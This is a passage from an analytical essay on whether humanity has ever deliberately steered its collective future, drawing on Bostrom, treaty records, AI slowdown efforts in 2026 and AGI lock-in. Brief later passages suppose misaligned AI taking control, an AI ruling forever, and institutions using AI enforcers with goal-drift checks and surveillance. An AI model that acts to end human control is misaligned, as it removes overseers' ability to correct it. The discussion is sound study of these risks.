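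Bostrom's examples of a singleton include governments, such as a democratic world republic or a dictatorship, but also a superintelligent machine that quietly enforces a few rules and a moral code that enforces itself. If people who follow the code treat one another better than they treat outsiders, joining may benefit an outsider once enough others have joined. The Chinese associations against foot-binding worked somewhat like this, since members' children could marry one another.

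He even counts a world in which all advanced cultures come to accept the same fundamental values. Accepting the same values would have to mean sharing goals, since A and B each value their own survival and still build the missile.

According to Bostrom, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems. This would remove one major obstacle to civilizational control, but it does not determine whose goals the singleton would pursue.

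### The semi-anarchic default condition

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks whether civilization could survive every technology it might invent without such an ability. He describes the present world as being in a "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three parts:

1. **Limited preventive policing.** States can't make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to do things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
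2. **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when states' vital security interests are at stake.
3. **Diverse motivations.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves this condition. "Devastation" means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting more than a decade. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

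In one of his examples, anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to use one and that no punishment would deter them. In a population of 8 billion, that is over 8,000 people. The police would have to stop nearly all of them before they acted.

If one person could release a disease that killed billions, good policing in most countries would not be enough to prevent it. Suppose each of 193 states has a 99% chance of preventing a release from its territory over ten years, independently of the others. The chance that they all succeed is 0.99¹⁹³, or about 14%. A state that refused to watch its citizens closely, perhaps because it valued their privacy, would endanger everyone, and under anarchy nobody has the authority to overrule it.

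In other cases the states themselves are the danger. If a new technology let whoever attacked first destroy the enemy and survive, states could go to war out of fear alone. Bostrom also imagines that the scientists who built the first atomic bomb had found a 1% chance that testing it would set fire to the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to find out whether it would. They would have wanted all of humanity to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Nazi Germany wouldn't wait.

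Bostrom doubts that states could agree on what to do if they waited until a danger appeared. Negotiations can take decades, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. The warning might come only days before the disaster. He points out that both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war was a real threat, yet several decades of effort brought only limited disarmament.

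But not all the dangers on his list result from anarchy. Some technology might carry a hidden risk that even a perfectly coordinated humanity would overlook. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to release the energy of about 6 megatons of TNT, but it released 15 because of an error in their physics that better coordination would not have corrected.

In his reply, *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns about the downsides of relying too much on governance. If he is right about the trend, humanity may be able to avoid devastation under present arrangements. Bostrom's argument still establishes the narrower point that even if humanity can avoid devastation with today's technology, it might lose that ability because of a new invention, without its institutions getting any worse.

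### Rules without a ruler

Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, argued in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) that states can form a society without a government over them. They recognise some common interests, accept rules and share institutions. In his account, these institutions include diplomacy, international law, the balance of power, the special role of the great powers and even war. For example, an ambassador can usually live safely in the capital of a hostile country because governments want the same protection for their own diplomats.

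Bull gives good reason to think that states can coordinate to some extent under anarchy. But the order he describes mostly lets them coexist, which is a much more modest goal than steering civilization, and it doesn't always protect individual states. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept the balance of power among themselves by dividing up Poland.

Wendt (1992), in *Anarchy is what States Make of it*, accepts that states must rely on themselves for security but denies that anarchy is the cause. American military power means something different to Canada than to Cuba, although both are weak neighbours of the United States. British missiles don't alarm the American government the way Soviet missiles did. In Wendt's view, governments learn from dealing with one another which are friends and which are enemies, and these expectations determine what they do under anarchy.

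Wendt describes three kinds of security system. In a competitive system, each state regards another's gain as its own loss. In an individualistic system, states care about their own security and are indifferent to that of other states. In a cooperative system, states treat the security of each as the responsibility of all. He calls only the first two self-help.

The missile example can account for much of this. If A regards B as a friend, it may think there is almost no chance that B is secretly building missiles, and so decide not to build its own. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945, and neither now prepares to fight the other. Waltz's supporters can reply that American protection is a large part of the reason, and that the friendship could end. That worry is reasonable, but it doesn't show that anarchy forces France and Germany to compete today.

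Still, states can create a system without being able to choose it. Wendt says that individuals face institutions as "more or less coercive social facts". If B still regards A as an enemy, A can't make the system cooperative by trusting B, and may just raise its own risk to 10%. But Wendt thinks states can deliberately try to replace selfish identities with shared ones. Such attempts would have to succeed reliably to count as control.

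### Whether a world state is coming

In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) argues that international anarchy will eventually give way to a world state, a single body with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. People and groups struggle to make others recognise them, and he thinks the logic of anarchy channels this struggle towards one. He argues that the process can stall for long periods, but that only a world state would be stable.

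Critics noticed the contrast with Wendt's earlier work. Shannon (2005) objects in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* that human free will and social construction have power over almost everything except death. If states make anarchy what it is, they should also be able to keep it.

Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually. He points to the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. The trend could also stop short of a single authority, because a few large blocs might be strong enough to resist one another indefinitely.

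Even if Wendt is right that a world state is inevitable, its arrival would not be an example of humanity controlling its future, because people can control only what is not inevitable. They might gain control afterwards, depending on how the world state made its decisions.

### The danger of a world authority

A world authority could also be worse than none. When one state adopts a ruinous economic policy today, its people can leave, its neighbours can show that something else works better, and a rival may overtake it. Bostrom notes that these protections would be missing if the whole world had one bad government. With good enough surveillance and mind control, such a government might also prevent any internal challenge, perhaps for ever. This would be lock-in, an arrangement so stable that later generations can't change it.

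Bostrom's proposal for a vulnerable world makes the problem worse. It includes surveillance that could stop almost any individual from preparing a massacre, and could also stop a protest. He acknowledges the danger of tyranny and leaves open whether the benefits outweigh it. He also says that, for the purposes of the vulnerable world hypothesis, one superpower strong enough to impose safety on everyone else would suffice. That might save civilization, but most of humanity would have no say in what the superpower did next.

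People who fear a world authority and people who fear international anarchy often both worry about an irreversible mistake. Anarchy could end in a war that kills everyone. A world authority could prevent that war, but it might also end the many experiments in government that anarchy allows. Which arrangement is worse depends on how likely each outcome is and on whether people could keep the power to replace the authority, and nobody has good evidence about either.

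### Control without a single holder

International anarchy means there is no world government, but humanity may still be able to control some things without one. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) reports that some scholars who favour more global authority want a formal world state, while others want a much looser system. So it matters whether states could reliably reach a common goal if nobody could give them orders.

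The fishing fleets can sometimes limit their catch enough for the fish to survive, even if nobody collects a levy. Suppose all ten owners meet every year and can count one another's boats. Each promises to hold back as long as everyone else does, and to expand permanently if anyone breaks the agreement. An owner who breaks it gains 2 in the first year and then loses 7 every year after that. Even an owner who cares only a third as much about next year's income as about this year's therefore has a reason to hold back.

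For this to work, the owners must believe one another's promises, see violations and be able to respond in time. If each owner expects the others to expand, they will all expand, and that outcome is just as stable. The arrangement would also fail if the first owner to expand could sink the other nine fleets, because that owner would not have to fear retaliation. Secret weapons programmes and wars that one side could win within hours are closer to this case.

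Anarchy rules out civilizational control by a single holder, but states can still jointly control an outcome if violations are easy to see, do harm slowly and leave the violator worse off. Anarchy makes control much less likely when one violator could ruin the outcome for everyone or when states must act quickly. It also makes changing course harder. Under an arrangement like the fishing agreement, each state has a reason to keep doing what the others expect. If the goal turns out to be bad, the states have to negotiate a new one without a vote that binds the minority.

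## The record of deliberate collective steering

States have no common ruler, but they have signed more than 250,000 treaties, according to Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Some of these treaties set goals for the whole world. If states reached such goals because of a treaty, they have directed the future at least some of the time.

A case counts as deliberate collective steering only if the parties shared a goal, decided to pursue it, and acted on that decision, and the outcome differed from what would probably have happened otherwise. The last condition always relies on an estimate, because nobody can observe that alternative. A case fails it if each party's own incentives would have produced the same result, as when fishing fleets agree to keep their boats afloat.

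The fairest standard is the goal that people set at the time:

| Plan or agreement | Goal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | No country has nuclear weapons | States never agreed to it |
| Smallpox programme, 1967 | No smallpox anywhere within ten years | The last natural case came ten months late |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | No nuclear powers beyond the existing five | Four other countries now have the bomb |
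| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Halve the use of the main CFCs by 1999 | Rich countries had almost stopped using them by 1996 |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Cut rich countries' emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels by 2012 | World emissions rose by about half |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Keep warming well below 2°C | Existing policies lead to nearly 3°C |

### The ozone layer

CFCs are gases that firms once put in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases drift up to the stratosphere and destroy the ozone there, which shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol.

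The cut they agreed on was too small. CFCs last for decades, so halving their use would only have slowed the damage. But as IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* explains, three expert panels review the science, the technology and the environmental effects, and the treaty's members can tighten the limits in response. By 1992 they had replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out, which rich countries had to finish by 1996. Poorer countries got more time and some money. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and eventually every member of the United Nations joined.

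The monitoring still worked thirty years later. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. NOAA, the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, reports that the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by mid-century.

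CFCs were fairly easy to restrict because few companies made them and most of their uses had substitutes. In an analysis described by the International Science Council, the scholars Charles Sabel and David Victor say that negotiators agreed on little at first and left chemical companies and local regulators to work out solutions together. Sabel and Victor think this approach could also help with greenhouse gases, although those come from many more industries.

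Scientific American's *How the Montreal Protocol Helped Save Earth from a Climate Time Bomb* describes a 2007 study of a world without the treaty. Even in a conservative scenario, CFCs would have had nearly half the greenhouse effect of all carbon dioxide emissions by 2010. The atmospheric scientist Susan Solomon estimates that there would have been about 2 degrees of extra warming by mid-century.

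But these estimates assume that CFC use would have kept growing, and some people were already cutting back. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) gives some of the credit to consumer boycotts and companies. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. It also had good reason to go further alone, since an official estimate put the cost of controls at about $21 billion and the benefits to Americans at over $1 trillion, even if no other country joined.

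A fairer comparison is probably a world in which the United States and a few other rich countries stop using CFCs while the rest carry on. China and India were about to build many refrigerators. Substitutes might not have been developed without regulation. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, stopped looking for them around 1980 because they would have cost more and nobody had to buy them. It started again in 1986, when regulation looked likely. The size of the treaty's effect is uncertain, but it is hard to see how nearly every country would have stopped using CFCs within 25 years without a treaty.

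### Smallpox

Smallpox still killed about 2 million people a year in the mid-1960s, although a vaccine had existed since 1796. Rich countries had eliminated the disease, but it survived in about thirty poorer ones. In 1959 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the goal of eradicating it, but they then spent very little on the effort. In 1966 they approved a budget of $2.4 million a year by a margin of two votes.

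Health workers began the campaign against smallpox with mass vaccination. They soon found that it worked better to search for cases, isolate the patients and vaccinate everyone nearby. The last person to catch the disease naturally was a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977. The campaign cost about $300 million, roughly what the United States spent every two years on keeping smallpox out.

Smallpox's biology made it much easier to eradicate. The virus has no animal host, its rash is easy to recognise, and one dose of a vaccine that survives hot weather gives good protection. Hardly anyone had an interest in keeping the disease, though the Soviet Union was secretly turning the virus into a weapon while giving the campaign more than a billion doses of vaccine. Failures were also recoverable, since a district that missed an outbreak one year could try again the next.

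The evidence that a collective decision made a difference is stronger for smallpox eradication than for any other case. Every country stood to gain from eradication, yet 170 years of separate national efforts had not achieved it, because no country could stop vaccinating while others still had smallpox. Without the decision, smallpox might have persisted as measles has. Measles also infects only humans and has had a good vaccine since the 1960s, but it still kills around 100,000 people a year.

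The eradication of smallpox is weaker evidence that people can reliably eradicate diseases, because they haven't eradicated any other human disease. The WHO set out to eradicate malaria in 1955 and gave up in 1969. In 1988 it set out to eradicate polio by 2000, and it still hasn't finished.

### Nuclear weapons

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Under the plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world, beginning with the mines. It would punish violations, and no state could veto the punishment. Once the controls were working, the United States would destroy its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before the controls were agreed.

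The American and Soviet governments both said they wanted a world without atomic bombs, but each proposed a plan that required the other to take the first risk. The American plan required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop its own programme while the United States still had a small arsenal. The Soviet plan required the United States to scrap that arsenal before it could check whether anyone else was building one. They never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

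Later agreements were less ambitious. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections, and in return they got access to civil nuclear technology. In 1963 President Kennedy had warned that up to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The world's stock of warheads has fallen by more than four-fifths since 1986, to about 12,000.

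It is much less clear how much of this the treaty achieved. Kennedy was giving a warning rather than a careful forecast, and many countries never wanted a weapon that was expensive and might make them a target. In the 1970s the United States stopped programmes in Taiwan and South Korea, largely by making them doubt that it would keep protecting them. The treaty probably helped, because inspections let neighbours check that they weren't in a race, and a uranium enrichment plant is fairly hard to hide. But if the two superpowers were mainly responsible, they were protecting their own lead as well as everyone's safety. Non-proliferation may owe less to humanity as a whole than any of the other cases here.

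### Emissions and the climate treaties

Chin and colleagues mention the Kyoto Protocol as one of the mechanisms humanity already has for setting goals. The countries that remained bound by its emissions targets met them, but the United States never ratified the protocol, Canada withdrew, and poorer countries had no targets. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 38 billion in 2025.

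Some of these successes were also certain from the start. When Russia agreed to keep its emissions at or below the 1990 level, Soviet industry had already collapsed and emissions were about a third below that level.

Climate change is harder to address than ozone depletion, mainly because a country that cuts its carbon emissions alone can spend more than it gains. Suppose that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage worldwide, $2 of it in the country that emits it. If cutting that tonne costs $20, the country loses $18 by acting alone, even though the world as a whole gains $80. With CFCs, the United States expected to gain dozens of times what it spent on cuts, whatever other countries did. Fossil fuels also provide about four-fifths of the world's energy, and no government could replace them as quickly as manufacturers could replace the CFCs in refrigerators.

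The Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target and has no penalty for missing it. Even so, forecasts of warming by 2100 have fallen from more than 3 degrees when countries signed it to a little under 3 now, in large part because the price of solar panels fell by about 90% in the 2010s. Germany helped by guaranteeing a high price for solar power from 2000, and China by building enormous factories, but both also wanted the industry for themselves. The climate treaties may have encouraged both countries. So diplomats seem to influence the temperature but not control it.

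### What treaties usually achieve

Four famous cases can't show how often steering works, because people remember the successes and the dramatic failures. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tried to look at all the evidence on treaties in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. Hoffman says in an article for Democracy Without Borders the team spent ten years on it, searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records. They found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Only 82 of these, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail for the researchers to combine their results statistically.

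Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, security and the sea had no measurable effect on average. A few may have done harm. After countries joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, child labour tended to rise. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that little will happen if they break them.

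In treaties outside trade and finance, the only design feature that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, while oversight, complaint procedures and transparency did not. This is some evidence against the hope that inspectors with no power to punish could prevent an arms race, although the average includes many human rights treaties, which governments can often break without retaliation from other states. In an interview for Nautilus's *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier adds that treaties among about five countries or fewer seem to do better than those with hundreds of signatories. Treaties also seem to have their largest effects early on, perhaps because negotiations attract public attention.

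One limitation of the study is that its averages reflect how clearly researchers can detect an effect more than how large it is. To combine results measured in children's heights, tonnes and dollars, the researchers converted each one to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty (the standard error). An effect of 2 with a standard error of 1 gives a Z of 2, while an effect of 10 with a standard error of 10 gives a Z of only 1.

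The other limitation is that researchers often measure a treaty's effect by comparing members with non-members, which is nearly impossible when every country has joined. A treaty that changed the whole world could therefore leave less statistical evidence than one that changed half of it. Still, the results make it hard to treat the ozone case as typical.

A defender of the no-control objection could fairly say that trade treaties work partly because they require countries to do what makes them richer anyway. But governments constantly face pressure from their own industries to raise tariffs, and a country that gives in can expect others to raise theirs. The fishing owners kept their agreement in the same way, by threatening to expand if anyone else did. Trade seems to be a collective action problem that states can usually solve.

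### Whether leaders can steer

A powerful individual might be able to steer events without a treaty. Tolstoy thought famous leaders were mostly labels for events beyond anyone's influence, while Thomas Carlyle thought a few great men largely made history. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) tested the narrower question of whether a country's economic growth depends on who leads it.

Simple comparisons of growth under different leaders can mislead, because a recession may drive a leader from office. Jones and Olken therefore studied leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths doesn't usually depend on the economy. Their data covered 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, and included 57 such deaths they could use. They compared growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after.

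If leaders make no difference, growth should change about as much across these deaths as it does between other five-year periods. Instead, the variance of the change was 31% higher. To turn this into the effect of a leader, Jones and Olken use a formula that, if successive leaders are unrelated in quality, comes to this:

θ = √((J − 1) × σ² ÷ T)

Here J is the ratio of the variance across deaths to the normal variance (1.312), σ is the usual year-to-year variation in growth (0.060), and T is the number of years on each side (5). The result is about 0.015, which means that replacing an average leader with one who is one standard deviation better (better than about five in six leaders) raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Over ten years that makes a country about 16% richer. When Jones and Olken repeated the test as if each leader had died five or six years earlier, the effect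 disappeared, as it should if the deaths were the cause.

The effect came from autocracies, where it was about 2.1 points. It was strongest when no party or legislature could restrain the ruler. The deaths of democratic leaders made no detectable difference. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year during the part of Mao's rule that the data cover, and by 5.9% a year afterwards.

This is good evidence against Tolstoy, but it concerns influence more than control. China grew slowly under Mao, but he didn't intend that. Growth also rose about as often as it fell after a leader's death, so an unconstrained ruler could turn out well or badly for everyone else. The result for democracies is consistent with voters and parliaments having some control. A democracy may carry on much as before when its prime minister dies partly because its institutions were already making the decisions.

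### The attempts to slow AI

In 2026 the companies that build the most capable AI systems began a new test of collective steering that is still under way. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed the idea, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

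They had something like a shared goal but had trouble turning it into a decision. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, name competition at home and abroad, profit, and opposition from President Trump as the main obstacles. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. Eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan.

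On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next major model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company wanted stronger safeguards and was not reacting to an incident. Smaller research projects are continuing and will make up for some of the delay. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei as saying that six weeks matters a lot when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It also notes that OpenAI has delayed work.

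A pause by one company may slow that company more than it slows AI. Suppose three firms expect to finish their next models in 20, 24 and 30 weeks. If only the first waits six weeks, it finishes in week 26, but the second firm finishes a comparable model in week 24. The first model arrives four weeks later than it would have, and the first firm loses its lead. If all three wait six weeks, the first model arrives in week 26 and the firms' relative positions don't change. This is presumably why Amodei wants a law. He has asked Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and to let the government halt the development of models that are too dangerous.

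David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford to comply with such rules and small ones can't. If he is right about the motive, a law would be weaker evidence of deliberate steering, since the companies would be following their ordinary interests, though it might still slow AI. But Anthropic's interests don't all favor delay. The company announced the delay eleven days after raising $81.3 billion on the stock market, and new shareholders don't usually want products to come later.

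A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Their essay was titled "People must remain in control of the future", according to *OpenAI и Anthropic предложили притормозить гонку за сверхинтеллектом*, a news report from Kyrgyzstan's 24.kg. The word "remain" implies that people are already in control, which Lee would presumably question.

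In September, the United States and China also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence". The two countries planned to share AI testing methods and set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

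On 19 November Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese state news agency, which said Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. But neither government put the military agreement into a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement also covers only the use of AI in war, not the speed of AI development. Bessent said it would not affect competition between the two countries, and the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips the same week, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent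 says*.

Trump has refused to slow AI down and opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it. After Shenzhen he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they destroyed trillions of dollars of value. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him telling reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". If he believes this, he has the same reason to continue as a state that builds a missile in case its neighbour does.

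By early December, the people trying to slow AI had a vague goal, no binding decision, and interventions that may have delayed some models by weeks. It is too early to call this a failure. According to the Business Times, large Democratic gains in November's elections have made a safety law more likely. Earlier efforts also took time: thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, and the smallpox campaign did little in its first seven years. But people could take thirteen years to act on the ozone layer because the damage built up slowly, and they may not have as long with AI.

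Only a few companies work at the frontier of AI, which is a helpful similarity to CFC production. A deal between two governments would also have the fewest possible parties, which the treaty evidence suggests is an advantage. In most other ways, AI looks more like nuclear weapons in 1946. The leading countries think their security depends on it, each wants the other to take the first risk, and a training run is easier to hide than a uranium mine. An AI company that stops development also has no substitute to sell comparable to the alternative gas DuPont could offer its customers.

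### How much people have steered, and what

These cases refute the strict claim that nobody has ever directed any part of the world's future. With smallpox, and very probably with ozone, people chose a worldwide outcome that their separate incentives had not produced, and they achieved it. The weaker claim that nobody usually directs the future is still quite well supported by rising emissions and by the evidence on treaties outside trade.

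The successes had several conditions in common. People could see the harm and measure whether it was shrinking. Few groups gained much from letting it continue, and those that did could switch to something else fairly cheaply. There was time to try again after a mistake. When one of these conditions was missing, as with fossil fuels or nuclear weapons, states settled for much less than they had said they wanted.

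All these goals were also preventive. Countries can agree to get rid of a virus or a gas without agreeing on how people should live. Nothing in the record resembles a decision about how humanity should live, such as whether to farm or to industrialise, and the climate treaties show how hard it is to change such a thing even slightly once billions of people depend on it. Humanity seems to have had civilizational control over only a few specific dangers, for some decades at a time, and mostly through a handful of governments. The current attempts to slow AI require more than that, because the leading states would have to hold back a technology that each of them still wants.

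## The ability to steer without the exercise of it

People can lose an ability they have never used. Someone who has never swum in the local lake loses the chance to do so when the council drains it. In the discussion of Garfinkel's objection, a participant called Pablo suggested that misaligned AI could destroy humanity's potential to control its future, even if people have never used that potential. One can accept this reply and still agree with the no-control objection about almost all of history.

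Another participant proposed a stronger version, in which humanity has had no meaningful control so far, AI will take control one way or the other, and shaping that transition is therefore humanity's first and last opportunity. This person then said the idea was basically Pablo's, but Pablo didn't claim that AI was bound to take control or that there would never be another chance. Garfinkel's original post includes a milder idea similar to both replies. He allows that humanity may have a rare opportunity to take control by coordinating well and then locking some things in, and that it could miss this opportunity by handling AI badly.

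### What a coalition can force

All of these replies depend on what humanity "could" do, a word to which game theorists give an exact sense. A coalition, meaning any set of parties that act together, can force an outcome if some combination of its members' actions would guarantee that outcome whatever outsiders do.

All ten fishing fleets together can force a result of 0 each by holding back. Four fleets can't force that, because the other six may expand. But if the four bind themselves to hold back, each gets at least minus 6, whereas each fleet gets minus 7 if all ten expand. The table gives the worst result for each member of a coalition, which occurs when every fleet outside it expands.

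| Fleets in the coalition | Worst result if all members hold back | Worst result if all members expand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | −7 |
| 3 | −7 | −7 |
| 4 | −6 | −7 |
| 7 | −3 | −7 |
| 10 | 0 | −7 |

A coalition needs at least four owners to guarantee its members more by holding back than by expanding. But any one of the four could raise its payoff by 2, to minus 4, by leaving, and the three that stayed would fall to minus 7. A member of the full coalition would also gain 2 by leaving. So the owners are able to do better, but their incentives lead them to expand unless something binds them, such as a deposit of 3 that each owner forfeits by expanding.

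By this definition, humanity has always had enormous abilities. A coalition of everyone has no human outsiders, so it can force any outcome that people are able to bring about. The foragers of 10,000 BC could have prevented farming, because each band only had to refrain from planting. But most bands didn't know that most of the others existed. They could have prevented it in the same sense that someone who doesn't know a safe's combination can open it by dialing the right numbers.

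Chin and colleagues' definition of control requires people to achieve their goals reliably, so guessing the right combination of choices by luck wouldn't count. It is therefore more useful to say that a group "could" do something only if its members can find out which joint choice works and can arrange to make it. Humanity has had much of this ability only since people could send messages around the world and check from a distance what others were doing. So the potential Pablo had in mind may be fairly new, even if the bare ability to refrain from farming is very old.

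Under this definition, humanity could also lose an ability it has never used. Suppose a machine that nobody can stop runs an eleventh fleet and always catches just enough fish to leave every owner at minus 7, whatever the owners do. Their incomes don't change, because they were all expanding and ending at minus 7 anyway. But they could have forced 0 before, and now they can't.

### Existential catastrophe as lost potential

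Writers on existential risk have long used the idea of potential. In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", as *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* recounts. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by which he means the futures still open to it, including those that depend on things not yet invented. Neither definition requires anyone to be steering now.

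*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives examples of such catastrophes that don't involve extinction. A nuclear war might leave a small population living at subsistence level, with no advanced civilization ever returning. Or an oppressive regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the world.

It is harder to say how much potential an event destroys. A comment on *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* discusses measuring this by counting the options people have left, but expresses doubt that this could work, because an objective count might reduce to a physical quantity, such as the number of ways to arrange particles. Two arrangements of the sand on a beach would then count as two options. Any sensible measure has to account for what the options are worth.

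Ord mentions two ways to measure humanity's potential, by the value of the best future still open or by the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible policy. Greaves suggests that, on the best understanding of "potential", losing potential is equivalent to losing expected value. Expected value normally depends on what people will probably do, so it gives little weight to an ability they probably won't use.

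Suppose the best future humanity could bring about is worth 100, and the future that will happen otherwise is worth 10. Humanity would have an 80% chance of the best future if everyone followed the best policy, but as people actually behave, the chance is 5%. Now suppose humanity loses the ability to reach the best future and nothing else changes.

| Measure of potential | Before | After | Share lost |
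|---|---|---|---|
| Best future still open | 100 | 10 | 90% |
| Expected value under the best policy | 82 | 10 | 88% |
| Expected value given how people behave | 14.5 | 10 | 31% |

This looks like an existential catastrophe by the first two measures, but by the third it is a serious loss and perhaps not an existential one. Anyone who answers the no-control objection by appealing to potential should therefore say which measure they mean.

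The potential for a good future also differs from the potential for human control. Greaves argues that replacing humans as the dominant species with another kind of being need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, if the newcomers were also intelligent and sentient. An AI that ruled forever and brought about the best possible future would end human control while fulfilling humanity's potential in this sense. So these definitions support Pablo's reply only if a good future depends on people's ability to steer, or is at least much more likely when they have it.

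### How lock-in could work

A surviving humanity permanently loses its potential only if something stops later generations from recovering it. Until now, even strict arrangements have tended to loosen. Writing preserves the words of a law much better than their meaning. In 1896 the US Supreme Court held that the Fourteenth Amendment allowed racial segregation, and in 1954 it held that the same words forbade segregation in public schools.

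Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI could make much more durable arrangements possible. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. With such AI, they think people could build institutions that would very probably pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They say little about whether anyone would want to do this.

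An institution of this kind would have to remember its aims, keep acting on them, and survive. Memory is the easiest part. If each copy of a document has a 1% chance of being damaged in any year, a single copy has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. Now suppose there are eleven copies in different places, and a machine compares them every year and restores any that differ from the majority. The text is lost only if six or more copies are damaged in the same year. If copies are damaged independently, the chance of this happening in a million years is less than 1 in 2,000.

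Keeping an institution loyal to its aims is harder. A dictator today has to rely on officials and soldiers who also want money, status or a quiet life, and who may eventually want a different dictator. AI systems could take over their jobs, and the institution could test these systems in simulated emergencies before trusting them, but they might still change as they learned. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a safeguard for an AI that enforces a constitution. Its makers would store copies of the original AI in several places and periodically reload it to check whether later systems still had the same goals. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go* compares this to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and letting them decide what the US Constitution means.

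The institution could also put a difficult question to many AIs with slightly different experience and follow the majority. This would correct random errors, as it does with the eleven copies, but not an error that all the AIs made. A vote wouldn't help, for example, if the same clever argument would persuade every AI to abandon the original aims. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a cautious institution could keep its AIs away from such arguments and, in the extreme case, halt progress in philosophy.

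In arguing that the institution could survive, Finnveden and his co-authors assume that it already has uncontested military and economic power. It could then store everything it needed at sites all over the planet, and its AIs could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival. The worst natural disasters would threaten it mostly by throwing up enough dust to block sunlight for a few years, so it would need another source of energy. They think that little could then dislodge it except an alien civilization or the eventual end of usable resources.

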